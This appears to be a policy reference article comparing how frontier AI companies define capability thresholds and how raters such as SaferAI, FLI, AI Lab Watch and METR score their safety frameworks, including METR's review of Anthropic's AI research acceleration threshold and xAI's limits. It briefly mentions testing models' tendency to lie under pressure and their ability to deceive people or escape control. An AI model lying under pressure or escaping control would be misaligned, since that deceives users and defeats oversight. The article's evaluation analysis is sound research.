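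METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic can defend its public statement because its central estimate was below 2, but no one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish a figure just below 2 from 2. METR estimated the speed-up in October at about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With a range that wide, whether Anthropic crossed the threshold depends on how it treats uncertainty. It was just below the threshold if crossing requires the best estimate to reach 2, but it would have been above it for some time if the threshold counts as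 crossed whenever the company cannot rule that out.

Another difficulty is that METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to a time before AI contributed much. If AI was already speeding up the work noticeably by 2025, METR's baseline rate is too fast for this comparison, so its estimate is too low.

There is also some room to argue the opposite, because Brinsa reports that most METR staff on the project judged progress on well-specified tasks to be about twice as fast, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall. Research also involves choosing problems and judging unclear results, where progress may be slower. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this qualification and summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around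 twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's combined index of capabilities, which is about a month of normal progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work. The second test seems more relevant to a threshold about automated research, but the threshold refers to the pace of overall progress, which the index is better suited to track.

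Outsiders would not have known about Model 2 without the risk report. Mowshowitz notes that including the newest internal models raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

Cotra's own opinion, based on METR's public findings, is that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In a securities filing that November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement is now fairly narrow, and it is possible only because Anthropic wrote down a number. Under Anthropic's earlier threshold, METR could criticise the survey but had no figure to compare with a pass mark.

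### What reviewers are allowed to see

These checks depend on the evidence companies provide, which a common standard for public reporting could improve. STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist that developers can use to present their evaluations more clearly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM to find easy ways for developers to make their chemical and biological tests clearer to readers, and to identify recommendations that may be hard to follow.

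The three reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison shows how developers already reported their tests, not whether they complied with the standard. A standard like this could address many of Stein-Perlman's complaints, such as missing human baselines or unclear elicitation. But even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a result, because the company may have used a version of the model, software around it or test questions that it keeps private.

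In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic similarly says it lets reviewers see more than the public because some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR is to publish the results. Anthropic says evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should not hold equity in the company they assess.

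Conditions have varied between reviews. For the May review, Anthropic could redact sensitive material and veto publication, though it did neither. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review in October, was subject to the same rights and drew only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic again made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The right to veto publication can still affect what the public learns, since readers may never hear of a blocked review. Anthropic reduced this danger for the May review by letting METR say publicly, throughout, that the review was under way.

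METR had much deeper access for the November assessment, but the report had more redactions. METR saw training and computing data, forecasts, and benchmark scores for internal models, and it interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it had to leave out.

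Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. This is harder than trusting a calculation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it. In May, by contrast, readers could see that "less than 50%" was the survey's lowest answer and decide for themselves whether that was a problem.

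Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to discuss verification and auditing until companies make structured, standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. METR's experience with Anthropic partly supports this. Reviewers with deep access could tell that the estimates were close to 2, but Anthropic had not specified how close an uncertain estimate must be to count as crossing the threshold.

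## Where the verdicts agree and where they conflict

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and METR all found that AI companies rarely define capability thresholds in measurable terms. No company scores above 25% on SaferAI's criterion for quantitative thresholds, and FLI said again in 2026 that such thresholds were rare. METR notes that xAI and Magic, "unlike most others", rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

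The raters agree less about individual companies. SaferAI, FLI and AI Lab Watch have all scored five large American and British developers. Anthropic comes first in every column below except risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, and xAI comes last or joint last in every column. The order of the other three depends on the rater.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis and evaluation | FLI, safety frameworks, December 2025 | FLI, safety frameworks, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, overall, July 2025 |
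|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | C+ (2.65) | B- | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ (2.55) | C+ | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C+ (2.45) | C | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | D+ (1.62) | C- | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D+ (1.50) | D | 3% |

### Shared criteria and shared evidence

The agreement between SaferAI and FLI is weaker evidence than it looks, because FLI adopted SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected. Only the grading, which FLI left entirely to its panel, was separate. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage in a framework, FLI's reviewers could easily have missed it too.

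SaferAI and FLI share criteria, and neither has a separate one for whether a company names the evaluation that goes with each threshold. FLI did notice that OpenAI's framework doesn't make this link, but no reviewer had to grade the omission.

There are smaller overlaps too. For its existential safety domain, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of technical safety research, and Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch on one of xAI's models.

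METR's comparison is the most independent of the four, and the passages it quotes support the shared finding. Its excerpts on thresholds for these five companies contain few figures, mainly OpenAI's fivefold speed-up of research, Meta's reference to software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and two limits set by xAI. Only xAI's limits are defined as results on a named test.

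### How closely the rankings match

A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same companies. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The coefficients below were calculated for this reference from the published scores, using Spearman's formula.

SaferAI's overall scores and FLI's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks put five developers in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap third and fourth place. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

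SaferAI's overall scores match the FLI grades much more closely than its scores for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. The correlation between those narrower scores and the same FLI grades is only about 0.1.

| SaferAI score | Correlation with FLI's framework grades, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.9 |
| Risk identification | 0.7 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0.1 |
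| Risk treatment | 1.0 |
| Risk governance | 0.6 |

FLI's panel ranks the five companies in the same order as SaferAI does on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and continued testing. The reviewers may not have been thinking of safeguards in particular, but FLI's framework grade is probably a better guide to other parts of a company's framework than to its thresholds.

All these figures are uncertain because they cover only five companies. If one of the two orders were random, the correlation would still be 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time (in 5 of the 120 possible orders). The 0.1 is even less certain because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all score 21% for risk analysis and evaluation. SaferAI rounded these scores, so the three could be in any order, and the correlation could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5.

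FLI also doesn't grade thresholds separately. Its reviewers could agree with SaferAI about every threshold, and the correlation could still be low if the reviewers gave more weight to the rest of the framework.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups read different texts. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while FLI's reviewers in 2026 read version 3.2 and a separate compliance framework. Google DeepMind and Meta had also published new documents by then. FLI's previous edition is a closer match to the texts SaferAI scored. FLI's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's second version, Google DeepMind's version 3.0, Meta's version 1.1 and xAI's framework of August 2025.

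The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the numerical scores behind its framework grades for that edition. These scores rank the five companies in the same order as the July 2026 grades, so the correlations are again 0.9 and 0.1. The change of versions therefore cannot explain why FLI's framework grades diverge from SaferAI's threshold scores.

The correlations for the earlier edition fall to about 0.6 and 0 when letter grades replace the numerical scores. The letters hide most of the companies' ranking, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+, and Meta and xAI both had a D+. The July 2026 figures may have the same problem, since FLI published only letter grades for the framework results in that edition.

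### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while FLI and AI Lab Watch rate Google DeepMind higher. The gap is wide in AI Lab Watch's ratings. Stelling and colleagues cite its scores as 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, although its July 2025 scorecard gives Google DeepMind 21%.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind at SaferAI is very small. Meta's scores on the four dimensions average 21.25%, and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%. Meta is six points ahead on risk analysis and evaluation, three on governance and one on risk identification, while Google DeepMind is seven points ahead on risk treatment. Giving risk treatment moderately more weight would reverse the order. Meta's published KRI score is eight points higher than its marks imply, and if this is an error, correcting it would cut Meta's overall lead roughly in half.

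Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference between their ratings and the others to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta commits more clearly to modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues argue that the other ratings include broader evidence, such as safety research and model cards, so the assessments complement rather than contradict each other.

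This explanation works well for AI Lab Watch, whose categories and weights show where the gap of about 16 points between Google DeepMind and Meta comes from. Nearly half of it comes from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scores 29% and Meta 1%. About a quarter comes from safety research, where they score 56% and 28%. Safety research also accounts for almost all of Meta's overall score of 5%. A company can write a clearer policy than its competitor and still test its models less thoroughly, so these scores do not conflict with SaferAI's.

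The explanation is less convincing for FLI. Its safety frameworks domain covers mostly the same topics as SaferAI's assessment and uses the same indicators, although its overall grade includes broader evidence. In December 2025, FLI's panel still put Google DeepMind 0.83 grade points ahead of Meta in that domain, based on versions of the frameworks that closely matched those SaferAI assessed. SaferAI and the panel must have judged some of the same passages differently or given them different weight.

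FLI reported in that edition that only Meta based its thresholds on outcomes, and praised its risk modelling. But it found that Meta covered too few risks, did not make clear who could halt development, and set the trigger for safeguards too high. FLI credited Google DeepMind with adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, and with early warning evaluations that leave a safety buffer.

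SaferAI noticed the problem with Meta's trigger too. Meta treats a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios, so even a very dangerous model might not count if a competitor's model could already do the same thing. Stelling and colleagues criticise this wording but still give Meta 50% for its policy on halting development, the joint highest score, because under their method they give credit for a clear threshold even if it is too high. FLI's reviewers could mark Meta down for setting the threshold too high.

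Meta's thresholds have since become more specific. FLI's evidence for its July 2026 edition also covers a second Meta document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, including a two-stage procedure for two of Meta's three cyber outcomes: an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and the automated discovery and use of serious software flaws. Meta first gives a model simple challenges. If the model scores below a threshold, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it scores higher, Meta tests it on complex challenges before deciding whether the risk is high.

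The first stage resembles the easier tests that Stein-Perlman recommended. Meta's procedure for loss of control also has two stages, a check for the minimum capabilities followed by harder, more realistic tasks. Large-scale fraud, the third cyber outcome, has no such threshold. Meta also doesn't disclose any benchmark or pass mark for chemical and biological weapons, which one of FLI's reviewers considered a serious threat.

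By contrast, FLI describes Google DeepMind's thresholds as qualitative throughout. On this indicator, FLI's evidence arguably favours Meta, as SaferAI's scores do. Yet FLI gave Meta's framework a C- and Google DeepMind's a C. SaferAI and FLI may agree on how well these two companies tie thresholds to tests, but they disagree about how much clear thresholds can make up for narrow coverage, weak governance and a trigger that is too high.

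### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's framework seems at first to be the exception to the shared finding, because it contains the pass marks that the other companies leave out. According to METR, xAI will deploy a system only if it meets two limits:

- it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio;
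- it is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

FLI and METR both describe xAI's framework as quantitative. But Stelling and colleagues write that xAI removed the draft framework's specific capability thresholds from the final version. These descriptions are compatible because the remaining numbers do not measure capability.

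The biology limit depends on how often a model answers restricted questions, regardless of how much it knows. If the benchmark contained 200 such questions, a weak model that gave useless answers to 12 of them would fail, while a model with expert knowledge that gave excellent answers to 8 would pass. The limit can show whether a model usually refuses, but not whether its help would be dangerous if someone got past the refusals. The MASK limit likewise concerns a model's tendency to lie, not its ability to deceive people or escape control.

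The draft and final texts also differ less in firmness than their titles suggest. In the draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) outlined thresholds that "could be used" for future models not yet in development. In the final Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) referred to thresholds it "may utilize". METR describes the two limits in stronger terms, quoting passages that call them acceptance criteria for deployment. Readers have to decide whether the introduction or the specific passage takes precedence.

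xAI released Grok 4 after the draft and before the final version. Stelling and colleagues report, citing AI Lab Watch, that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. This does not establish that xAI broke a promise, although it looks bad for the company. The draft applied only to models not in development in February 2025, so it may not have covered Grok 4, and xAI had not committed to using those thresholds.

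xAI's final framework has no numerical limit for cyberattacks. In the passage METR quotes, xAI relies on outside tests in which its models remained less capable than human professionals. It uses its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse and says it will reassess the risk in future releases. xAI therefore uses human professionals as a reference point, but does not specify which test result would make it add safeguards.

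METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, and its summary quotes xAI's introductory sentence about thresholds the company may use. But neither of xAI's limits clearly describes a dangerous ability, so on a strict reading the count would be eight.

SaferAI's score of 0% for xAI on quantitative deployment KCIs seems too low. Stelling and colleagues write that no company specifies a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, and they give a refusal rate above 99% as an example. xAI's threshold, an answer rate below 1 in 20, is the same kind of standard with a laxer number, since it means a refusal rate above 95%. SaferAI gives xAI 10% for quantitative KRIs, so it may have counted the figure as a poor measure of capability, but the figure would make more sense as a measure of safeguards. It would still deserve only partial credit, because xAI does not explain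 why 95% is enough or whether the questions include attempts to get around the model's refusals.

In its evidence sheet, FLI instead objects that xAI's limits apply to the risk left after safeguards, that they are not tied to any particular threat scenario, and that xAI does not specify which safeguards go with them. xAI mentions safety training, system prompts and filters in its framework but does not explain when it would strengthen them.

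xAI could have made at least one of these connections fairly easily. Its framework describes five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its systems should withhold detailed help. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published example of a risk model in any framework. xAI therefore has a threat scenario, a benchmark on the same subject and a pass mark. To connect them, it would have to show which step each restricted question belongs to and why one answer in 20 leaves the risk acceptable. An attacker stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

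FLI's reviewers went further and called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding, because no procedure connects a breach to a deployment decision. That is slightly too strong for the two limits, which METR quotes as conditions for deployment. But the reviewers are right that xAI names no one who must apply them. A limit on deployment also does little to control a model xAI uses only internally.

Neither OpenAI's High threshold nor xAI's biology limit completely links a dangerous ability to a test result. OpenAI's framework describes the ability but does not include a pass mark, while xAI's gives a test and a pass mark but does not connect them to a level of dangerous ability. A rating that counted the numbers in each framework would still favour xAI.

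These verdicts concern xAI's August 2025 text, which xAI has since replaced. It published a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on December 31, 2025 (xAI, 2025), and another version dated June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026). FLI collected evidence for its July 2026 grades until June 3, too early to include the June version, but it still used the August text instead of the December one.

### Why the raters reach different conclusions

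The verdicts conflict mainly because raters examine different things, read different versions of the frameworks, disagree about what counts as specific, and combine the parts of an assessment differently.

Differences in what raters examine matter most in comparisons with AI Lab Watch. Its overall scores have a rank correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's overall scores, calculated as before, but about −0.2 with SaferAI's scores for risk analysis and evaluation. AI Lab Watch mostly asks whether companies have done useful things, such as running good tests, and a framework's wording has little effect on the answer, so neither correlation is evidence that one rater made a mistake.

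Differences between framework versions have little effect on the ranking of these five companies but can completely change a finding about one of them. SaferAI gave Meta 0% for quantitative thresholds, and FLI later recorded quantitative benchmark thresholds for two of Meta's cyber outcomes. The findings probably differ because the thresholds come from the document Meta published in 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, and not because either group misread Meta's framework.

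A company's grade can change without any change to its framework. FLI used the same xAI text in both editions, but xAI's framework grade fell from D+ to D. OpenAI's text also stayed the same, and its grade remained C+. Between editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, which may partly explain xAI's lower grade.

Raters also mean different things by a "specific" threshold. METR may count a single sentence that refers to thresholds. SaferAI gives credit for firm wording, several tiers of capability and numbers. FLI's reviewers mainly complain about the lack of numbers, but also consider whether a threshold has any consequences. xAI's framework does well if judged on whether it contains numbers, but badly if judged on whether those numbers would change a decision.

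SaferAI and FLI's reviewers both credit Google DeepMind for using RAND's security levels. However, according to FLI's evidence sheet, the company adopts RAND's security goals and principles, not the concrete measures that RAND describes. A numbered security level may therefore be less measurable than it sounds. FLI read version 3.1 of the framework and SaferAI scored a different version, but the two versions use the levels similarly enough that the same question arises about both.

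Raters weight the parts of a framework differently, and very different frameworks can get the same total. SaferAI gives Anthropic and xAI 21% each for risk analysis and evaluation, but it scores Anthropic much higher on both qualitative and quantitative thresholds and slightly higher on quantitative standards for deployment safeguards. The two companies tie on justifying paired thresholds and on halting development.

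xAI catches up partly through its risk tolerance, which counts for 35% of the dimension. Stelling and colleagues give it 13% there, because it puts figures on catastrophic misuse, while Anthropic scores below 10%. A clear description of the harm is useful, but it does not help anyone recognise a model that could cause it. On the narrower question of whether a company has described a dangerous capability and a way to measure it, SaferAI's own marks put Anthropic clearly ahead of xAI.

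## How ratings respond when companies rewrite their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published new or revised frameworks since SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024. Their scores have also changed, but a lower score doesn't always mean a weaker framework, because the rater may have changed its method or scored the same passage differently the second time.

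### SaferAI's scores since 2024

SaferAI's first edition gave six companies scores out of 5. TIME reported that Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, a "moderate" rating. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI scored 0. TIME also reported that in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than before, while xAI and Meta had improved the most.

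| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | – | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The October 2024 column gives the grades out of 5 as percentages. Google DeepMind's figure is based on Semafor's report that it scored twice as high as Meta.

Stelling and colleagues stopped counting system cards and research papers between the two editions, although Semafor described both as the same analysis. A company that publishes a lot of research could lose points from this change even if its framework had improved. The gains for Meta and xAI are easier to interpret because neither company had a framework in October 2024. By February 2025, Meta had published one and xAI had published a draft.

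SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, blamed part of the fall in Anthropic's rating on a change the company made days before releasing its Claude 4 models. TIME described this as removing commitments to tackle insider threats, but the change log kept by Anthropic (2026) describes a narrower change. The company's security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard still covered ordinary employees. The timing looks bad, but an amended footnote can hardly explain most of a nine-point drop on a scale with 65 criteria.

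Campos also criticised Google DeepMind for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information. The release is relevant to the company's conduct, but under the new method it should not have affected the framework's score. Google DeepMind replied that the ratings left out much of its safety work, which they did by design.

The last two columns of the table are more comparable. Anthropic and Meta did not revise their frameworks between the two editions those columns cover, yet each lost a point, so a difference of that size may come from rescoring or small changes to the criteria. xAI and Google DeepMind did publish new versions, after which xAI lost two points and Google DeepMind lost none.

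### Google DeepMind's weaker wording and its unchanged score

Google DeepMind's rating stayed at 20%. This is surprising because Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework was weaker than version 2.0 in five ways, one of which concerned the capability thresholds.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Refers to dual-use scientific protocols and a self-replicating agent | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" |
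| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |

Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". It allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that its model adds little risk beyond that already posed by competitors' models. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company promised to update safety cases, but in version 3.0 it says it may update them if monitoring shows a need.

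Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's marks on several criteria in response to changes in version 3.0 of its framework, including the criteria for qualitative thresholds and risk tolerance. Losses like these have little effect on the overall score. Under SaferAI's weights, a fall from 50% to 25% on qualitative thresholds lowers it by about half a point. Version 3.0 also improved in places, such as by covering harmful manipulation, and these gains could have offset the remaining loss. A reader needs the criterion-level marks from both editions of the ratings to follow a change in thresholds.

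xAI, which also dropped the draft's capability thresholds, mostly changed verbs. Stelling and colleagues note that "would" became "may" throughout its August 2025 text. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify", and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards disappeared. These changes lowered xAI's marks for outside verification, escalation and sharing information.

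The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set up a dedicated workstream to look for new categories of risk, but OpenAI has since removed that commitment. It would stand out today, because no company scores above 10% for committing to find previously unknown risks, and nine of the twelve score 0%.

Some of these revisions may have been sensible. A company might drop "2x" because it has learned that it cannot measure the rate. Stelling and colleagues say that unless companies provide change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell this kind of revision from a weakened commitment.

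### Anthropic's version 3 and its compliance framework

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its safety framework with version 3.0 in February 2026, it published its reasons. It has revised the framework four times since. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
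| Known weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Nearly the same, but only for chemical and biological weapons |
| More advanced weapons | Substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes | Replacing scarce specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons |
| Automated AI research | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically faster scaling | One level: replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
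| Cyberattacks | No threshold, but "active assessment" | Not covered |

The biggest change was to the rules on automated research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling out that threshold was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also stopped committing to an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

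Anthropic removed an early-warning threshold just as its models were getting close to it. The threshold was hard to assess, as METR's criticism of the staff survey showed, but Anthropic could have kept it and improved the survey. Version 3.4 says it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds but adds none.

The threshold that remained has become clearer. In version 3.0, a model reached it by compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and within six weeks Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. Version 3.4 includes an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years of such gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity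 would probably achieve less, because doubling the input need not double the progress.

The new weapons threshold is also more concrete than the old one. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later models cannot raise the baseline. But Anthropic has improved its descriptions of thresholds more than their links to tests. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

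Cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons now appear only in the separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework. Since February, however, the compliance framework has covered more kinds of risk than the policy, so a rater who reads only the policy will find no cyber threshold.

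In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, five days after METR had called an earlier crossing plausible. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on results from current ones. On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

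### Meta's 2026 framework

Meta's revision went further towards naming tests, at least for cyberattacks. Its earlier framework only described the dangerous abilities, but the April 2026 version adds the two-stage benchmark procedure for two of the three cyber outcomes. Meta still has not disclosed a benchmark or pass mark for chemical and biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised its grade for Meta's framework from D+ to C-, and Meta moved from sixth to fourth place overall. FLI attributes the progress to more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, and it still advises Meta to make its thresholds measurable, so the benchmarks may have had little to do with the better grade. They would also add little under SaferAI's method, where raising Meta's mark for quantitative thresholds from 0% to the current maximum of 25% would raise its overall score by about half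 a point.

### Pause commitments

Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic and three other companies for weakening such pledges, which they thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI advised Anthropic to reverse the change.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that Anthropic had a reason not to announce that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

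Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. In 2024 the company still presented its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, acknowledges in his personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that readers could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

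Williams and Freund first reacted negatively when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then became more favourable. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would not honour. But they note that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying deployment would not get the same reaction. Anthropic also used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises more only if others do the same or it has a clear lead.

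Other companies also tie their caution to their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues cite an argument by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. They also warn that if each company measures itself against the rest, one company's lower standard lowers the reference point for everyone. FLI found a similar dependence in AI companies' recent calls for the option to slow down. These calls are conditional on many well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and they do not define what would trigger a pause.

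FLI raised Anthropic's framework grade from C+ to B- in the same edition in which reviewers criticised the company's retreat. This is possible because a reviewer can consider the lost commitment serious and still give more credit for detailed risk reports and promised outside audits. SaferAI's method would lower Anthropic's score only slightly. If the mark for its halting policy fell from 50% to 0% and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop by about 1.6 points, just enough to put it behind OpenAI. METR might not record the change at all, since it counts even a passing mention of pausing, and Anthropic's policy now says that the company remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

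Anthropic has since used that freedom, at least to delay a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company was holding back its newest model to develop better protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But because no published rule required the delay, outsiders have no standard for judging whether six weeks is enough.

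### What the law requires

Laws now affect what companies write in their frameworks. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice and supplying a framework to the EU AI Office. Measure 4.1 of the code calls for "measurable" risk tiers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and covers models used only internally. Violating a framework carries a fine of up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

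The EU code requires the thresholds themselves to be measurable, while SB 53 mostly holds a company to whatever it has written. A threshold such as "meaningful uplift" could satisfy a duty to describe thresholds, but it is hard to call it measurable unless the company also names a test and a result. So far the EU requirement has led to few public pass marks. FLI classed every threshold in Anthropic's compliance framework as qualitative, though companies may give the AI Office more detail than they publish.

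SB 53 could also encourage vagueness, since breaches of precise promises are the easiest to prove. Before any fines existed, Anthropic had two compliance problems that arose only because its policy was specific. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days past its three-month limit, and it then extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it considered better, and conceded that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

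Two invented examples suggest that fines mainly discourage precise promises about procedure. In the first, a company promises four rounds of tests a year and has a 10% chance of finishing each one late. If each late round can bring a fine of up to $1 million, its expected fines are at most $400,000 a year, which it could avoid by promising to test "regularly". In the second, the same company has promised to halt at a threshold, and a six-week delay would cost it $300 million in sales. A $1 million fine is too small to make it stop, and also too small to explain why it would delete the promise. Reputation, or the fear of stronger legal action, is a likelier reason for dropping a promise to pause.

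The dates are also evidence against the fines being the main cause of vague wording. Before SB 53 became law in September 2025, Anthropic had already lengthened its testing interval and narrowed its security standard, and xAI had changed "would" to "may". Anthropic made its research threshold more precise in 2026, when the law was in force. A precise threshold may have been easier to write once crossing it no longer risked a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plans for that threshold include security research, monitoring of its internal AI development and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold. This fits its argument about incentives, although a single case cannot establish that argument.

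### Whether companies write to the ratings

SaferAI and FLI hope that public ratings will lead companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially if their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also acknowledge that ratings could encourage companies to make impressive promises mainly for their reputation.

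Companies have at least started to cooperate with FLI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in December 2025, five leading companies took part in FLI's survey for the first time. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. But FLI counts survey participation as an indicator, so a company can improve its grade by answering the survey without changing its framework. In July 2026, the number of companies answering was still five.

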